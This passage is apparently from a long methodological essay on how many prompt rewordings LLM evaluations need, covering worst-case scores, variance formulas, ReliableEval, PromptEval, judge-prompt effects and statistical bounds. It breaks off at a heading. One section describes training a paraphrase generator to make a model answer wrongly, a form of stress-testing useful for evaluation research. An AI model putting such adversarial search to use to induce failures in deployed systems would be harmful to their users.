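The published table can be used to check the assumption of even spread. If the assumption held, the estimate would be the same on average regardless of the number of wordings, but it falls from 6.7 with five wordings to 5.1 with eight and 3.3 with eleven. This suggests that very low scores are sparse, so lower ones keep appearing as the sample grows, and that even 3.3 may be too high. Even under ideal assumptions, sampling error would make an estimate from 100 requests uncertain by nearly two points either way. The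 3.3 figure is therefore more useful as evidence that the floor is below 9.38 than as an estimate of the floor.

### An upper bound that people call a lower bound

Cao and colleagues call the worst score a "lower bound" on a model's performance. *MultiQ&A* (2025), which tests GPT-3.5 Turbo on altered questions, uses the same term for its worst-case measure. The term is correct for the wordings tested, since none of them scored lower.

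The observed worst score is an upper bound on the true worst score across the whole population of wordings, just as the measured all-correct rate is an upper bound on the true rate. An evaluator can say that the model's worst-case score is 9.38 or less, but a buyer who reads "lower bound" as a guarantee of at least 9.38 is mistaken. The upper bound also requires valid rewordings and reliable scores, because random error in a judge's scores can make the lowest of the eleven too low.

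Minimum scores are also noisier than averages. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studied a related minimum, a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. When researchers chose the best of several prompts, chance alone produced an apparent gain about three times as large in that minimum as in accuracy on the whole test. Findings about the minimum also replicated less often. Cao and colleagues published no error bars, so a difference like the one between Mistral-7B's worst score of 4.22 and Gemma-2B's 4.42 could be noise.

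The subset method of Cao and colleagues is a good way to put worst-of-n scores from tests of different sizes on a common n. With N wordings in total, the ith lowest score is the minimum of a random n of them with probability

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the sorted scores by these probabilities gives the expected worst-of-n score. An evaluator with eleven wordings can thus report what a test with five would have found, 13.95 for Llama-2-70B-chat, and compare it with someone else's five.

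Ignoring n can make a remedy look much better than it is. Cao and colleagues had the model write one response to all eleven wordings at once, by averaging the probabilities it gave to each next word. The worst score of Llama-2-70B-chat rose from 9.38 to 31.36. But with only one response per request, the worst, average and best scores are identical, so 31.36 is in effect a worst-of-one score. The comparable score without the remedy is 29.18. A user who started with a different wording would give the system a different set to average over, and might get a worse response.

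### Can an evaluator predict the worst wording?

Ten rewordings could be enough if evaluators knew which ten to choose. Cao and colleagues tried to identify bad wordings in advance, but none of the methods they tried worked.

They first asked whether the same wordings are bad for every model. For each request, they ranked the eleven wordings by each model's score and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W averaged 0.238 for the seven models, which they call weak agreement. The agreement is weaker than 0.238 suggests, because seven unrelated rankings would give about 0.14 on average. A W of 0.238 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.11 between pairs of models.

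Even models from the same family show little agreement on which wordings are bad. W was higher within families, at 0.443 for the three Llama models and 0.548 for the two Gemma models, but it tends to be higher when there are fewer rankings to compare. Unrelated rankings would average 0.33 for three models and 0.5 for two. The observed values correspond to rank correlations of only about 0.16 and 0.10.

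Information from inside the model didn't help much either. Cao and colleagues tried several sources:

- Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. In about 45% of requests it had little or no correlation with the score, and in the rest the correlation was about as often positive as negative.
- They trained a small network to read a model's hidden states, its internal representation of the prompt, and choose the better of two wordings. It did little better than guessing.
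- They asked the models themselves. Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better of two wordings 53% of the time, and 59% of the time when the choice was between the best and the worst.

Fu and Barez (2025) were more optimistic in *Same Question, Different Words*. They used the same 100 requests and measured the distance between the hidden states that two wordings produce in Llama-2-13B-chat. The score tended to drop more when the worst wording was further from the original, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Because this correlation compares requests, the distance may help to show which requests have a very bad wording, but not which of ten wordings is the bad one.

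They also found that the worst wording was further from the original than two rewordings typically are from each other. That could be true of every rewording if the ten that GPT-4 wrote resemble one another more than they resemble the original. It would be fairer to compare the worst wording's distance from the original with the other nine rewordings' distances from it.

Newer results for shared templates are just as discouraging. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five wordings of each instruction given to models that grade text. They sorted the differences between wordings into six types, such as whether the instruction assigns the model a role, and found none that consistently raised agreement between models. Prompts closer in meaning did not produce more consistent grades either. In the three datasets for which they rank the five wordings,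 the original came third or fourth.

### Sampling wordings and searching for failures

An evaluator who doesn't know which wordings cause failures can either draw wordings at random or search for failures. Random sampling is slow to find rare failures. By the (1 − p)^n formula, if a model fails on 1% of wordings, ten random ones have about a 10% chance of including a failure, and it takes 69 to raise that chance to 50%. But the share of failures in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the population.

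A search tries many rewordings and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. If someone writes 500 rewordings of that question and keeps the five that fail, the model scores zero on the resulting test. This test proves that failures exist, and it lowers the upper bound on the worst case much faster than ten random rewordings would. But it doesn't show that the model handles 99% of rewordings correctly. To recover that figure, a reader would need to know how many rewordings the evaluator tried and where they came from.

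Evaluators can also train a model to search for rewordings that cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* trained its paraphrase generator in two stages, first to vary the wording while keeping the meaning, and then to cause wrong answers. After the first stage, a single rewording made LLaMA-3.1-8B fail on 39.27% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly. After the second stage, it failed on 55.06%.

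Part of that increase comes from a judge model accepting more rewordings as equivalent. A failure counts only if the judge accepts the rewording, and the share accepted rose from 80.37% to 87.46%. Among accepted rewordings, the failure rate rose from roughly 49% to 63%. Unlike random sampling, a search also favors rewordings that the judge wrongly accepts. A rewording that changes the meaning can easily cause a wrong answer, and if the judge accepts it, the training rewards it like any other success.

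### *Humanity's First Exam*

The most prominent recent test built by searching for prompts that models fail is *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original and three variants. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it in four attempts. They later cut each family from five prompts to four, usually by dropping the variant that models passed most often.

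The filter can keep easy prompts. Seven models attempt each prompt four times, which gives 28 chances for a failure, so a prompt that models get wrong only 2% of the time would pass the filter 43% of the time. Current models do well on most of the remaining prompts, and GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of them correctly on a single attempt.

The results nevertheless show how quickly a worst-case score can fall for current models. Gemini 4 Carbon has a 93.8% chance, averaged over prompts, of answering one prompt correctly four times in a row, and an 80.5% chance of doing so on all four prompts in a family. If its failures were unrelated across a family's prompts, the second figure would be about 77.4%, so each added variant lowers the score almost as much as a separate task would. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the score falls from 97.5% to 92.4%.

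Different models also failed on the same prompts more often than in the work of Cao and colleagues. In families where at least three of the 18 models failed, the prompt that the most models failed on accounted for an average of 61% of the failures, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on a random prompt. In one family, 15 models failed on the same prompt. If a test is built by searching for prompts that one model fails on, those prompts will be harder than others for a second model only if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

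The benchmark is a reasonable basis for comparing models on these 544 prompts and for checking whether later models improve. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the collection ended, so their failures didn't affect which variants passed the filter, although Kelly and colleagues did use results from some evaluated models in the final audit. The benchmark can't measure the failure rate on everyday requests, and the researchers say the prompts are not a uniform sample of those requests. It also doesn't give a true worst case, since a longer search might find harder variants.

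Many of the variants aren't rewordings. An edit may rename people, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, and Kelly and colleagues describe these edits as "not necessarily answer preserving". Two different answers within a family can therefore both be right, so the benchmark measures whether a model is always correct, not whether it always gives the same answer. When a model fails only one variant, the cause may be a harder picture rather than the wording, since about 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image.

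## How many rewordings does a reliable average need?

To estimate an average, an evaluator needs enough ordinary wordings for the easy and hard ones to balance out, but doesn't have to find the worst one. The number depends mostly on what the evaluator rewords. If every question in a large benchmark is reworded separately, one or two rewordings per question are usually enough. If all the questions share a template, the evaluator needs anywhere from two to nearly two hundred templates, depending on how much the model's score varies between them.

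### Four sources of error

Suppose an evaluator asks N questions under each of V shared templates, and runs every combination R times. If the questions and templates are random samples, the variance of the average score is

variance = question variance / N + template variance / V + interaction variance / (N × V) + run variance / (N × V × R)

Each numerator is a variance component, which measures how much single answers vary because of one source. Question variance comes from some questions being harder than others. Template variance comes from some templates raising or lowering the score on the whole benchmark. Interaction variance comes from templates that help with some questions and hurt with others. Run variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same prompt.

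If a model has 80% accuracy and each right answer counts as 100 and each wrong one as 0, single answers have a variance of 80 × 20, or 1,600. Suppose 1,000 of that comes from questions, 9 from templates, 400 from the interaction and 191 from runs. The template component, though small, gives the benchmark score a standard deviation of 3 points between templates. The table shows the standard error of the average (roughly its typical distance from the true value) under six designs.

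| Design | Model calls | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 template, 1 run | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 questions, 1 template, 1 run | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 template, 10 runs | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 questions, 10 templates, 1 run | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 questions divided among 10 templates | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 questions, each with its own rewording | 1,000 | 1.3 |

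With a single template, asking ten times as many questions barely makes the average more reliable, and running each question ten times helps even less. Every question shares the same template error, so averaging over more questions can't remove it, and the standard error never falls below 3 points.

Adding more questions can even make the result more misleading, because the usual error bar shrinks around a value that is off. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Language models judged the same pairs. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% interval covered the true value reasonably often at 100 matches per model, but only 78% of the time at 2,000. The "true value" was the average over three judges and five prompts,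 so both the choice of judge and the prompt wording contributed to the error.

Rewording each question separately avoids the problem. With k rewordings per question, the formula becomes

variance = question variance / N + wording variance / (N × k) + run variance / (N × k × R)

Every term is divided by N, the number of questions, so adding questions reduces all of the error. This assumes that the rewordings have nothing in common. If the paraphrase generator makes every question more formal, and formality lowers the model's score by two points, adding questions won't remove that shift, just as it wouldn't remove the effect of a shared template.

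An evaluator who needs shared templates can get most of the same benefit without extra model runs by dividing the questions among ten templates at random, as in the fifth row of the table. However, this makes it hard to compare the templates themselves. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade text, shows each of its 880 items under only one pair of instruction templates. A difference between two templates could therefore just as easily come from the items shown with them, and *JudgeSense* does not claim that any template is more stable than another.

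### Rewordings per question

When each question has its own rewordings, using more than a few does little to make the average more precise. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, or 2,131 prompts per model. With the variances from the example above, a benchmark of 222 questions would have a standard error of 2.7 points with one version of each, 2.3 with three, 2.2 with ten and 2.1 with an unlimited number. Ten versions could still be worthwhile for studying individual questions, but adding new questions would improve the average more.

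*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found the same pattern in a test that varies the details of mathematics problems. The test has 100 problem templates, equivalent to questions here, with 20 versions of each. Going from five versions to ten reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from ten to twenty reduced it by another 3%. Adding more versions could have reduced it by at most a further 3.4%. The remaining error of 2.29 points came mainly from having only 100 templates, and halving it would take about 400.

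### Shared templates

For shared templates, the number depends on the standard deviation of the score between templates, s, and on the error margin, m. For 95% confidence, and counting only template error,

V = (1.96 × s / m)²

With a standard deviation of 3 points and a margin of 1 point, this gives 34.6, so the evaluator needs about 35 templates. The evaluator would need 4 templates if the standard deviation were 1 point and 189 if it were 7 points. Halving the margin quadruples the number of templates needed.

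The formula leaves out the error from sampling questions, which is correct for a claim about this benchmark's own questions. For a claim about all questions of that kind, 35 templates won't make the average accurate to within a point unless the benchmark is also large.

### The spread needs more templates than the average

To use this formula, the evaluator has to know the standard deviation, and a few templates give a very poor estimate of it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is the estimate multiplied by these numbers:

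| Templates | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

If a pilot with four templates finds a standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could be anywhere from 1.7 to 11.2 points, so a one-point margin could require from 12 to about 480 templates. A pilot with ten templates that finds the same standard deviation narrows this to between 17 and 116, which is still a wide range to plan around.

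Thirty-five templates are enough to estimate the average to within one point, but they only narrow the standard deviation to between 2.4 and 3.9. Estimating the standard deviation to within 20% takes about 50 templates, and to within 10% nearly 200. Comparing how sensitive two models are to wording therefore takes many more templates than reporting their averages.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial from November 2026, shows how wide these intervals can be. Kishore simulated language models that rated 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the rating instruction. The estimated variance between wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996, so the upper end was nearly nineteen times the estimate. Kishore advises using six to ten vetted paraphrases to make the estimate "far more stable". This would help, but even with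 ten, the upper end of the interval for the standard deviation is 2.7 times the lower end.

Real scores may also not follow a normal distribution. If one template in twenty breaks the answer format and halves the score, a sample of ten will include no such template about 60% of the time, and the measured spread will then be too small.

### ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a procedure for choosing the number of templates from data. It has four steps:

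1. The evaluator chooses an error margin and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The paper proposes a margin of 0.01, or one percentage point, and a risk of 0.1.
2. The evaluator defines the set of acceptable prompts. For multiple-choice questions, the paper varies the wording of the instruction, the order of the answers, their labels and the separators between them, and treats every combination as equally likely.
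3. The evaluator runs one reference model on a pool of 100 random draws from this set and treats its average over the pool as the truth. For each n from 1 to 100, the evaluator takes subsets of n draws and records how far their averages are from the pool's. The answer is the smallest n for which nearly all of these distances are within the margin.
4. The evaluator draws n prompts at random, tests every model on them and reports the distribution of scores.

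In practice, "nearly all" means 95%. The rule takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the distances and compares its upper end with the margin. Because the distances have no sign, only the 5% above that end can exceed the margin when the rule is met, so the rule is stricter than the stated risk of 0.1.

Lior and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks, with Llama-3.3-70B as the reference. Their charts mark the resulting n without giving its value, but it can be estimated from the mean and variance they report for each model on each benchmark, assuming scores are normally distributed. In the table, the number before the slash is the n their rule would give if each model served as its own reference. The number after it is the n the model would need if the target were all possible prompts rather than just the pool of 100.

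| Model | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 / 35 | 11 / 12 | 1–2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 / 39 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67 / 196 | 8 / 8 | 55 / 120 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 / 16 | 66 / 189 | 1–2 |
| Grok 3 | 11 / 12 | 8 / 8 | 4 / 4 |

The small numbers are rough because the paper rounds variances to four decimal places, but the large ones are clear enough to show that no single number of rewordings suits every model and benchmark.

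The two numbers in a cell differ because step 3 compares subsets with the pool they came from. A subset of 67 contains two thirds of the pool, so its average is bound to be close to the pool's. At n = 100 the subset is the whole pool, so the measured error is zero however much the model's score varies. For DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the real error with 100 prompts would still be about 1.4 points in either direction. The procedure therefore can't show that 100 prompts are too few. The problem hardly matters when n is small compared with the pool.

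*The Instability of Safety* (2025) has the same problem and acknowledges it. It measured how often a few samples of a model's response give the same verdict on refusal as all 20, so the agreement at 20 is 100% by construction. The samples differ in random seed and temperature rather than wording, but the same arithmetic applies to rewordings.

A more serious problem is that the number of prompts the reference model needs may be too few for other models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B needs about four prompts, but four would leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average uncertain by nearly 7 points either way. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama needs eight, which would leave DeepSeek-V3 uncertain by nearly 4 points. Lior and colleagues do show that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gives a safe upper bound for Llama-3.3-70B, but those two models come from the same family.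 It would be safer to check every model's variance after the first few prompts and add more for those that need them. The reference run is also the most expensive, at $420 for Llama-3.3-70B compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other four models.

The procedure is also not useful for judging estimates of the spread, although its definition of reliability covers them. The definition requires the estimated variance to be within 0.01 of the true variance. The largest variance in the paper is 0.0051, so an evaluator who reported a variance of zero for every model would meet this requirement.

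### What the ReliableEval numbers measure

Lior and colleagues leave the effect of benchmark size to future work, but the variance formula largely predicts it. The variance they measure between prompts is the template variance plus a second term, the interaction and run variance divided by the number of questions. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. If GPT-4o's answer to each question changed independently from one prompt to the next, this alone could produce a variance of up to 0.0012, compared with the 0.0009 they report. GPT-4o might therefore need 35 prompts on this benchmark even if no prompt is better than another overall. In that case, a longer benchmark of the same kind would need fewer.

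The MMLU test used 5,700 questions, so the same effect could produce a variance of only about 0.00003. Most of the 0.0002 variance reported for Llama-3.3-70B must therefore come from prompts that raise or lower its score overall.

Each SimpleQA draw changed the questions as well as the wording, picking a new set of 1,000 out of about 4,000. The choice of questions alone gives a variance of 0.00015 to 0.0002, which is most of the variance the paper reports for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other four models, the table therefore mostly shows how many draws it takes to average out the choice of questions, not the wording.

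They also conclude from the overlapping distributions of scores that there is "often no definitive winner" between models. Overlap alone doesn't show this, because all the models answer the same prompts. If a prompt lowers two models' scores by 3 points each, the difference between them stays the same. Only the part of the prompt's effect that differs between models adds error to a comparison. An evaluator should subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, then apply the formula to the standard deviation of those differences. It may be much smaller than the standard deviation of either model's scores.

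### PromptEval

Testing 100 templates on every question takes 100 times as many model calls as testing one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called PromptEval that estimates the scores of all 100 templates with one to four times as many calls as testing one. It tests each question under only a few templates and predicts the remaining answers.

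The prediction comes from a model that psychologists use for exams. Every template i has an ease θᵢ, every question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

The method chooses which answers to collect by repeatedly pairing a template that has the fewest answers so far with a question that also has the fewest. It then fits the θs and βs to the results. Each template's estimated score combines its real answers with predictions for the questions it wasn't paired with, and the 100 estimates give the median, the 5th percentile and other percentiles.

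In this model, a template that helps on one question must help on all of them, so it can't help with algebra and hurt with law. For example, a template that raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 55% on one question must raise it from 90% to about 92% on an easier one. The model can treat the interaction in the variance formula only as random noise, and the proof that the estimates converge assumes the model is correct. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce the problem by fitting each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately.

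The smallest budget was 200 answers per subject, or two for each of the 100 templates. Two answers are too few to judge a template, so the more accurate versions of the method also use features of its text, such as line breaks and colons or a numerical summary of its meaning, to draw on results from similar templates. These versions estimated the median accurately with 200 answers but needed more for extreme percentiles. An evaluator who cares about the 5th percentile, which the paper suggests for users who know little about prompting, should therefore plan for more than 200 answers per subject.

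To estimate only the average, an evaluator doesn't need this method, because dividing the questions at random among the templates already gives an unbiased estimate. The method is useful when the evaluator wants the distribution. Even then, it describes only the 100 templates in the pool, not other possible phrasings.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, scores varied relatively little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Both findings fit the formula if templates mostly help in some subjects and hurt in others, because these effects offset each other in the overall average. A 10-point range over 100 normally distributed scores corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, so getting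 a one-point margin of error within a subject would take an average over about 16 templates.

### Does wording explain 3% of the variance or half?

Two published estimates of how much wording matters are shares of different quantities, so the large gap between them isn't necessarily a disagreement. Messing found that prompt terms explain 2.7% of the variance on MMLU. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which Messing cites and which also tested MMLU, found that changes to the input explain close to half of performance variance.

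Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers into variance between questions and variance within a question when its prompt changes. Within-question variance made up about half of the total for most open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares describe how often a model's answer to a given question switches between right and wrong.

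Messing splits the variance of the benchmark average by source, such as questions and prompts, and divides each component by the number of items from that source in the study. Questions accounted for about 80% of the resulting variance, even though the study averaged over 200 of them. The four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%.

Averaging alone can explain much of the gap. Suppose wording accounts for half the variance in single answers, questions account for the other half, and no prompt is better than another overall. In an average over 200 questions with four prompts each, the variance from questions is divided by 200 and the variance from wording by 800. Wording then accounts for a fifth of the variance instead of half, with no change in the model.

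The rest probably comes from what each study counted as a change of wording. Romanou and colleagues included typos, deleted words, stray quotation marks and added personas, while Messing allowed only prompts that kept the task, content and answer format the same. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points over six benchmarks, while the worst word-level change (a category that includes typos) lowered it by 6.49. But GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes any random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound.

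That last condition matters because a single faulty template can determine whether the effect of wording looks trivial or dominant. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and had many of its responses cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

The 2.7% also depends on averaging over four prompts. With only one, the prompt terms would be four times as large, and their share would be about 10%. If the claim is only about those 200 questions, asking them all removes question variance, and wording becomes a main source of the remaining error. This is why adding prompts still reduced error in the study. Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls. A plan that asked every question before adding prompts had about half the error of one that used a single prompt. A plan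 that ran every question three times did worst, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best plan.

### When a model does the grading

When another model grades the answers, the wording of its instructions can also affect the scores. Messing studied this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses, five wordings of the judge's prompt and three judge models. The wording by itself explained less than 0.5% of the variance. The interaction between wording and judge explained 12.4%, so a wording that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient. These effects largely cancel out when scores are averaged over the judges, but they remain in full when an evaluator uses only one judge.

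The 12.4% is again for an average, this time over 15 combinations of five prompts and three judges. Many evaluators use only one prompt and one judge. Undoing the averaging suggests that the interaction would then account for nearly half of the variance.

Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The published shares imply that three judges with one prompt would have cut it by about 39%, and three prompts with one judge by about 17%. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would have reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. For this benchmark, adding a second judge reduces the error more than adding a second wording, and either helps more than repeating runs.

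A simulation in Kishore's tutorial supports the same conclusion, although its variances are invented for illustration. It uses a coefficient that is 1 when all the differences between ratings reflect real differences between the texts. One run of one prompt on one model gave 0.74, and five runs raised this only to 0.78. Four calls per text gave 0.84 with four prompts on one model, and 0.88 with two prompts on each of two models. Repeated runs agreed closely with each other, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard measure, so an evaluator who checked only that agreement would have thought the ratings much more dependable than they were.

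Averaging over prompts and judges also makes a score harder to game. Messing estimates that if a developer submits 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best result, noise alone adds 56 points to the model's Chatbot Arena rating with one judge and one prompt. The gain falls to 46 points with five prompts and one judge, and to 32 points with five prompts and three judges.

### Gaps between languages

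An evaluator may care more about the gap between two models' average scores, such as those of an English model and a Spanish one, than about either average. A single wording can create a gap by suiting one model better. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by training English models on a set of documents and Spanish models on translations of them. If the translation kept the content, the models should have learned the same information.

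On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smallest English model nevertheless scored 2.3 points higher. The test checked which answer option the model assigned the highest probability, so an option's exact wording affected the result. Janeiro and colleagues used a method they call ParaEval, which rewords the answer options but not the questions and scores each option by its most probable wording. As the number of wordings per option rose from 1 to 13, the gap fell from 2.3 points to 0.5.

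The language itself was not the main cause. An English model trained on text translated into Spanish and back also scored 2.3 points below the original English model, but the gap shrank to 0.1 points with about six wordings per option. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the model trained on back-translated text went from 4.4 points behind the original to 1.3 points ahead.

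ParaEval uses extra wordings differently from the variance formula. Averaging over more randomly chosen wordings makes the estimated gap more precise but doesn't change its expected size. ParaEval takes the best wording of each option, and that maximum rises as wordings are added, as the any-correct rate does. A model's score can still move either way, because wrong options get better wordings too. The English model's score on ARC-Easy, for example, fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. Reports of ParaEval results should therefore state the number of wordings. The curve alone also can't show that the true gap is zero. For the largest pair of models on a harder version of the test, the gap passed through zero and reversed. The stronger evidence for a zero gap is that the models had the same training content, which most evaluators who compare languages can't arrange.

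## What does a test that finds no failure show?

A clean test, in which a model answers every tested wording of a question correctly, can rule out high failure rates but can't prove that the rate is zero. Testing more wordings can rule out lower rates.

By the (1 − p)^n formula, a model with a pass rate of q = 1 − p gets through t independent wordings with probability q^t. A model with a 60% pass rate gets through ten wordings only 0.6% of the time, so ten correct answers are strong evidence against a pass rate that low. A model with a 90% pass rate gets through them 35% of the time, so they are hardly any evidence against 90%. By convention, evaluators reject every pass rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Solving q^t = 0.05 gives the lowest pass rate that remains:

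lower bound on the pass rate = 0.05^(1/t)

Published evaluations commonly use five rewordings, but a model that passes on all five could still fail on 45% of the ways to word the question. Five passes with no failure therefore support a pass rate of only at least 55%, and ten support at least 74%. Supporting 90% takes 29 wordings with no failure, 95% takes 59, 99% takes 299 and 99.9% takes 2,995.

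If t wordings produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/t, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 30 wordings, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%, but with five it gives 60% instead of 45%.

The 95% means that if an evaluator tests many questions this way, at most about 5% of them will get a bound above their true pass rate. It is not the probability that a particular question's pass rate is above its bound. Most questions that pass ten wordings may have true pass rates far above 74%. In the earlier example of a benchmark where 70% of the questions never fail, the questions that pass ten wordings would fail on only 0.9% of further wordings, on average. The bound allows a failure rate as high as 26% because it uses no information about other questions.

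The calculation also requires the rewordings to be drawn independently. An evaluator who asks a paraphrase generator for one rewording at a time will sometimes get the same one twice, and should keep both, because removing duplicates gives rare phrasings more weight than the generator does. The bound then applies to wordings from that generator, and applying it to real users' wordings requires a separate argument.

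### When the test finds a failure

For a test with some failures, the standard tool is the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put an upper limit on how often a model that screens requests misses an attack. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would produce as few failures as observed, or fewer, only 5% of the time.

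Suppose a model fails on one wording out of 30. With a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^30 and the chance of exactly one is 30p(1 − p)^29. Setting their sum to 0.05 gives p = 14.9%, so the pass rate is at least 85.1% with 95% confidence, compared with 90.5% if the model had passed all 30. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives the upper limit on the failure rate for k failures in n wordings, including the zero-failure case (k = 0).

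The two-sided version leaves 2.5% at each end and runs from 0.08% to 17.2%, so a report should state which version it uses. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. It gives a range from −3.1% to 9.8%, and a range of zero width for a test with no failures.

The table shows how many wordings an evaluator needs to support a pass rate with 95% confidence.

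| Pass rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These numbers assume that the evaluator fixed the size of the test in advance. An evaluator who plans 29 wordings, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 46 and perhaps to 61 has three chances to succeed. If the true pass rate is exactly 90%, this raises the chance of wrongly concluding that it is higher from 5% to about 9%.

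### Stopping early

*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) uses the zero-failure bound to audit whether further training has made a model worse at a question. A rewording is a counterexample if training lowered the model's probability of the right answer by more than a set threshold, relative to its gain on a related question. Otherwise it is clean. The same statistics would work for any pass-or-fail check.

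For each question, the audit has two stages:

1. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, writes a varied batch of 100 rewordings. If any of them is a counterexample, the auditor reports it and stops.
2. If none is, GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each write up to 100 new rewordings, in separate calls. The auditor updates the bound after each one and may stop at any time.

Wang and colleagues prove that an auditor can check their bound after every wording without making the test less reliable. Repeated checks usually do make a statistical test less reliable, because each one is another chance of a false conclusion. Take a question with a true pass rate of 90%. The bound stays below 90% through the first 28 wordings without a failure, so an auditor who stops there makes a true claim. It first exceeds 90% at the 29th, and the model passes all 29 only 4.7% of the time. Any later false claim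 would also require passing those 29, so further checks don't raise the chance of a false claim above 4.7%.

This argument works only if one failure is enough to decide the result. The test multiplies a running total by 1/τ for each wording that passes, where τ is the pass rate to be ruled out, and by zero for each wording that fails. It rejects τ when the total reaches 20. After one failure, the total and the bound on the pass rate both stay at zero.

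The binomial interval's lower bound stays above zero after one failure because the interval counts that failure as one result among a fixed number. If a model fails on one of 100 wordings, the interval supports a pass rate of at least 95.3%, while the bound of Wang and colleagues is 0%. Both bounds are valid, since no pass rate is below zero, but only the binomial bound helps estimate how often the model fails. Wang and colleagues mainly want to know whether a counterexample exists, and one failure is enough to show that it does.

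The reported results average these bounds over all the questions in a benchmark. A question with a 99% pass rate has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 test wordings, which would make its bound zero. The average is therefore closer to the share of questions with no failures found than to an estimate of the pass rate.

### Separate wordings for searching and testing

The 100 search wordings can't count toward the bound, although including them would reduce the testing needed. The formula assumes independent draws, and GPT-5.6 Terra writes these wordings as a batch, with instructions to vary them and avoid duplicates.

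Selection would be a problem even if the search wordings were independent. Suppose 1,000 questions each fail on 5% of wordings. About six of them will pass a search of 100 wordings by luck. If the auditor reused those wordings, each of the six would get a lower bound of 97% on its pass rate, although its true pass rate is 95%. The error rate would still be below 5% over all 1,000 questions, but it would be 100% among those that received a certificate. Testing with new wordings would almost certainly find failures in all six.

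The same problem arises when an evaluator compares several templates and reports the best. If 20 templates each have a true failure rate of 10%, and the evaluator tries each on 29 different inputs, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 62%. Jawad and colleagues avoid this by writing their candidate prompts with one set of data and testing them on another. They also divide the permitted chance of error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each is allowed 0.25% instead of 5%, which requires 57 inputs without a failure instead of 29. Their second method writes new prompts in response to earlier test results, and it strictly limits what the search can learn from the test data.

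### Several paraphrase generators

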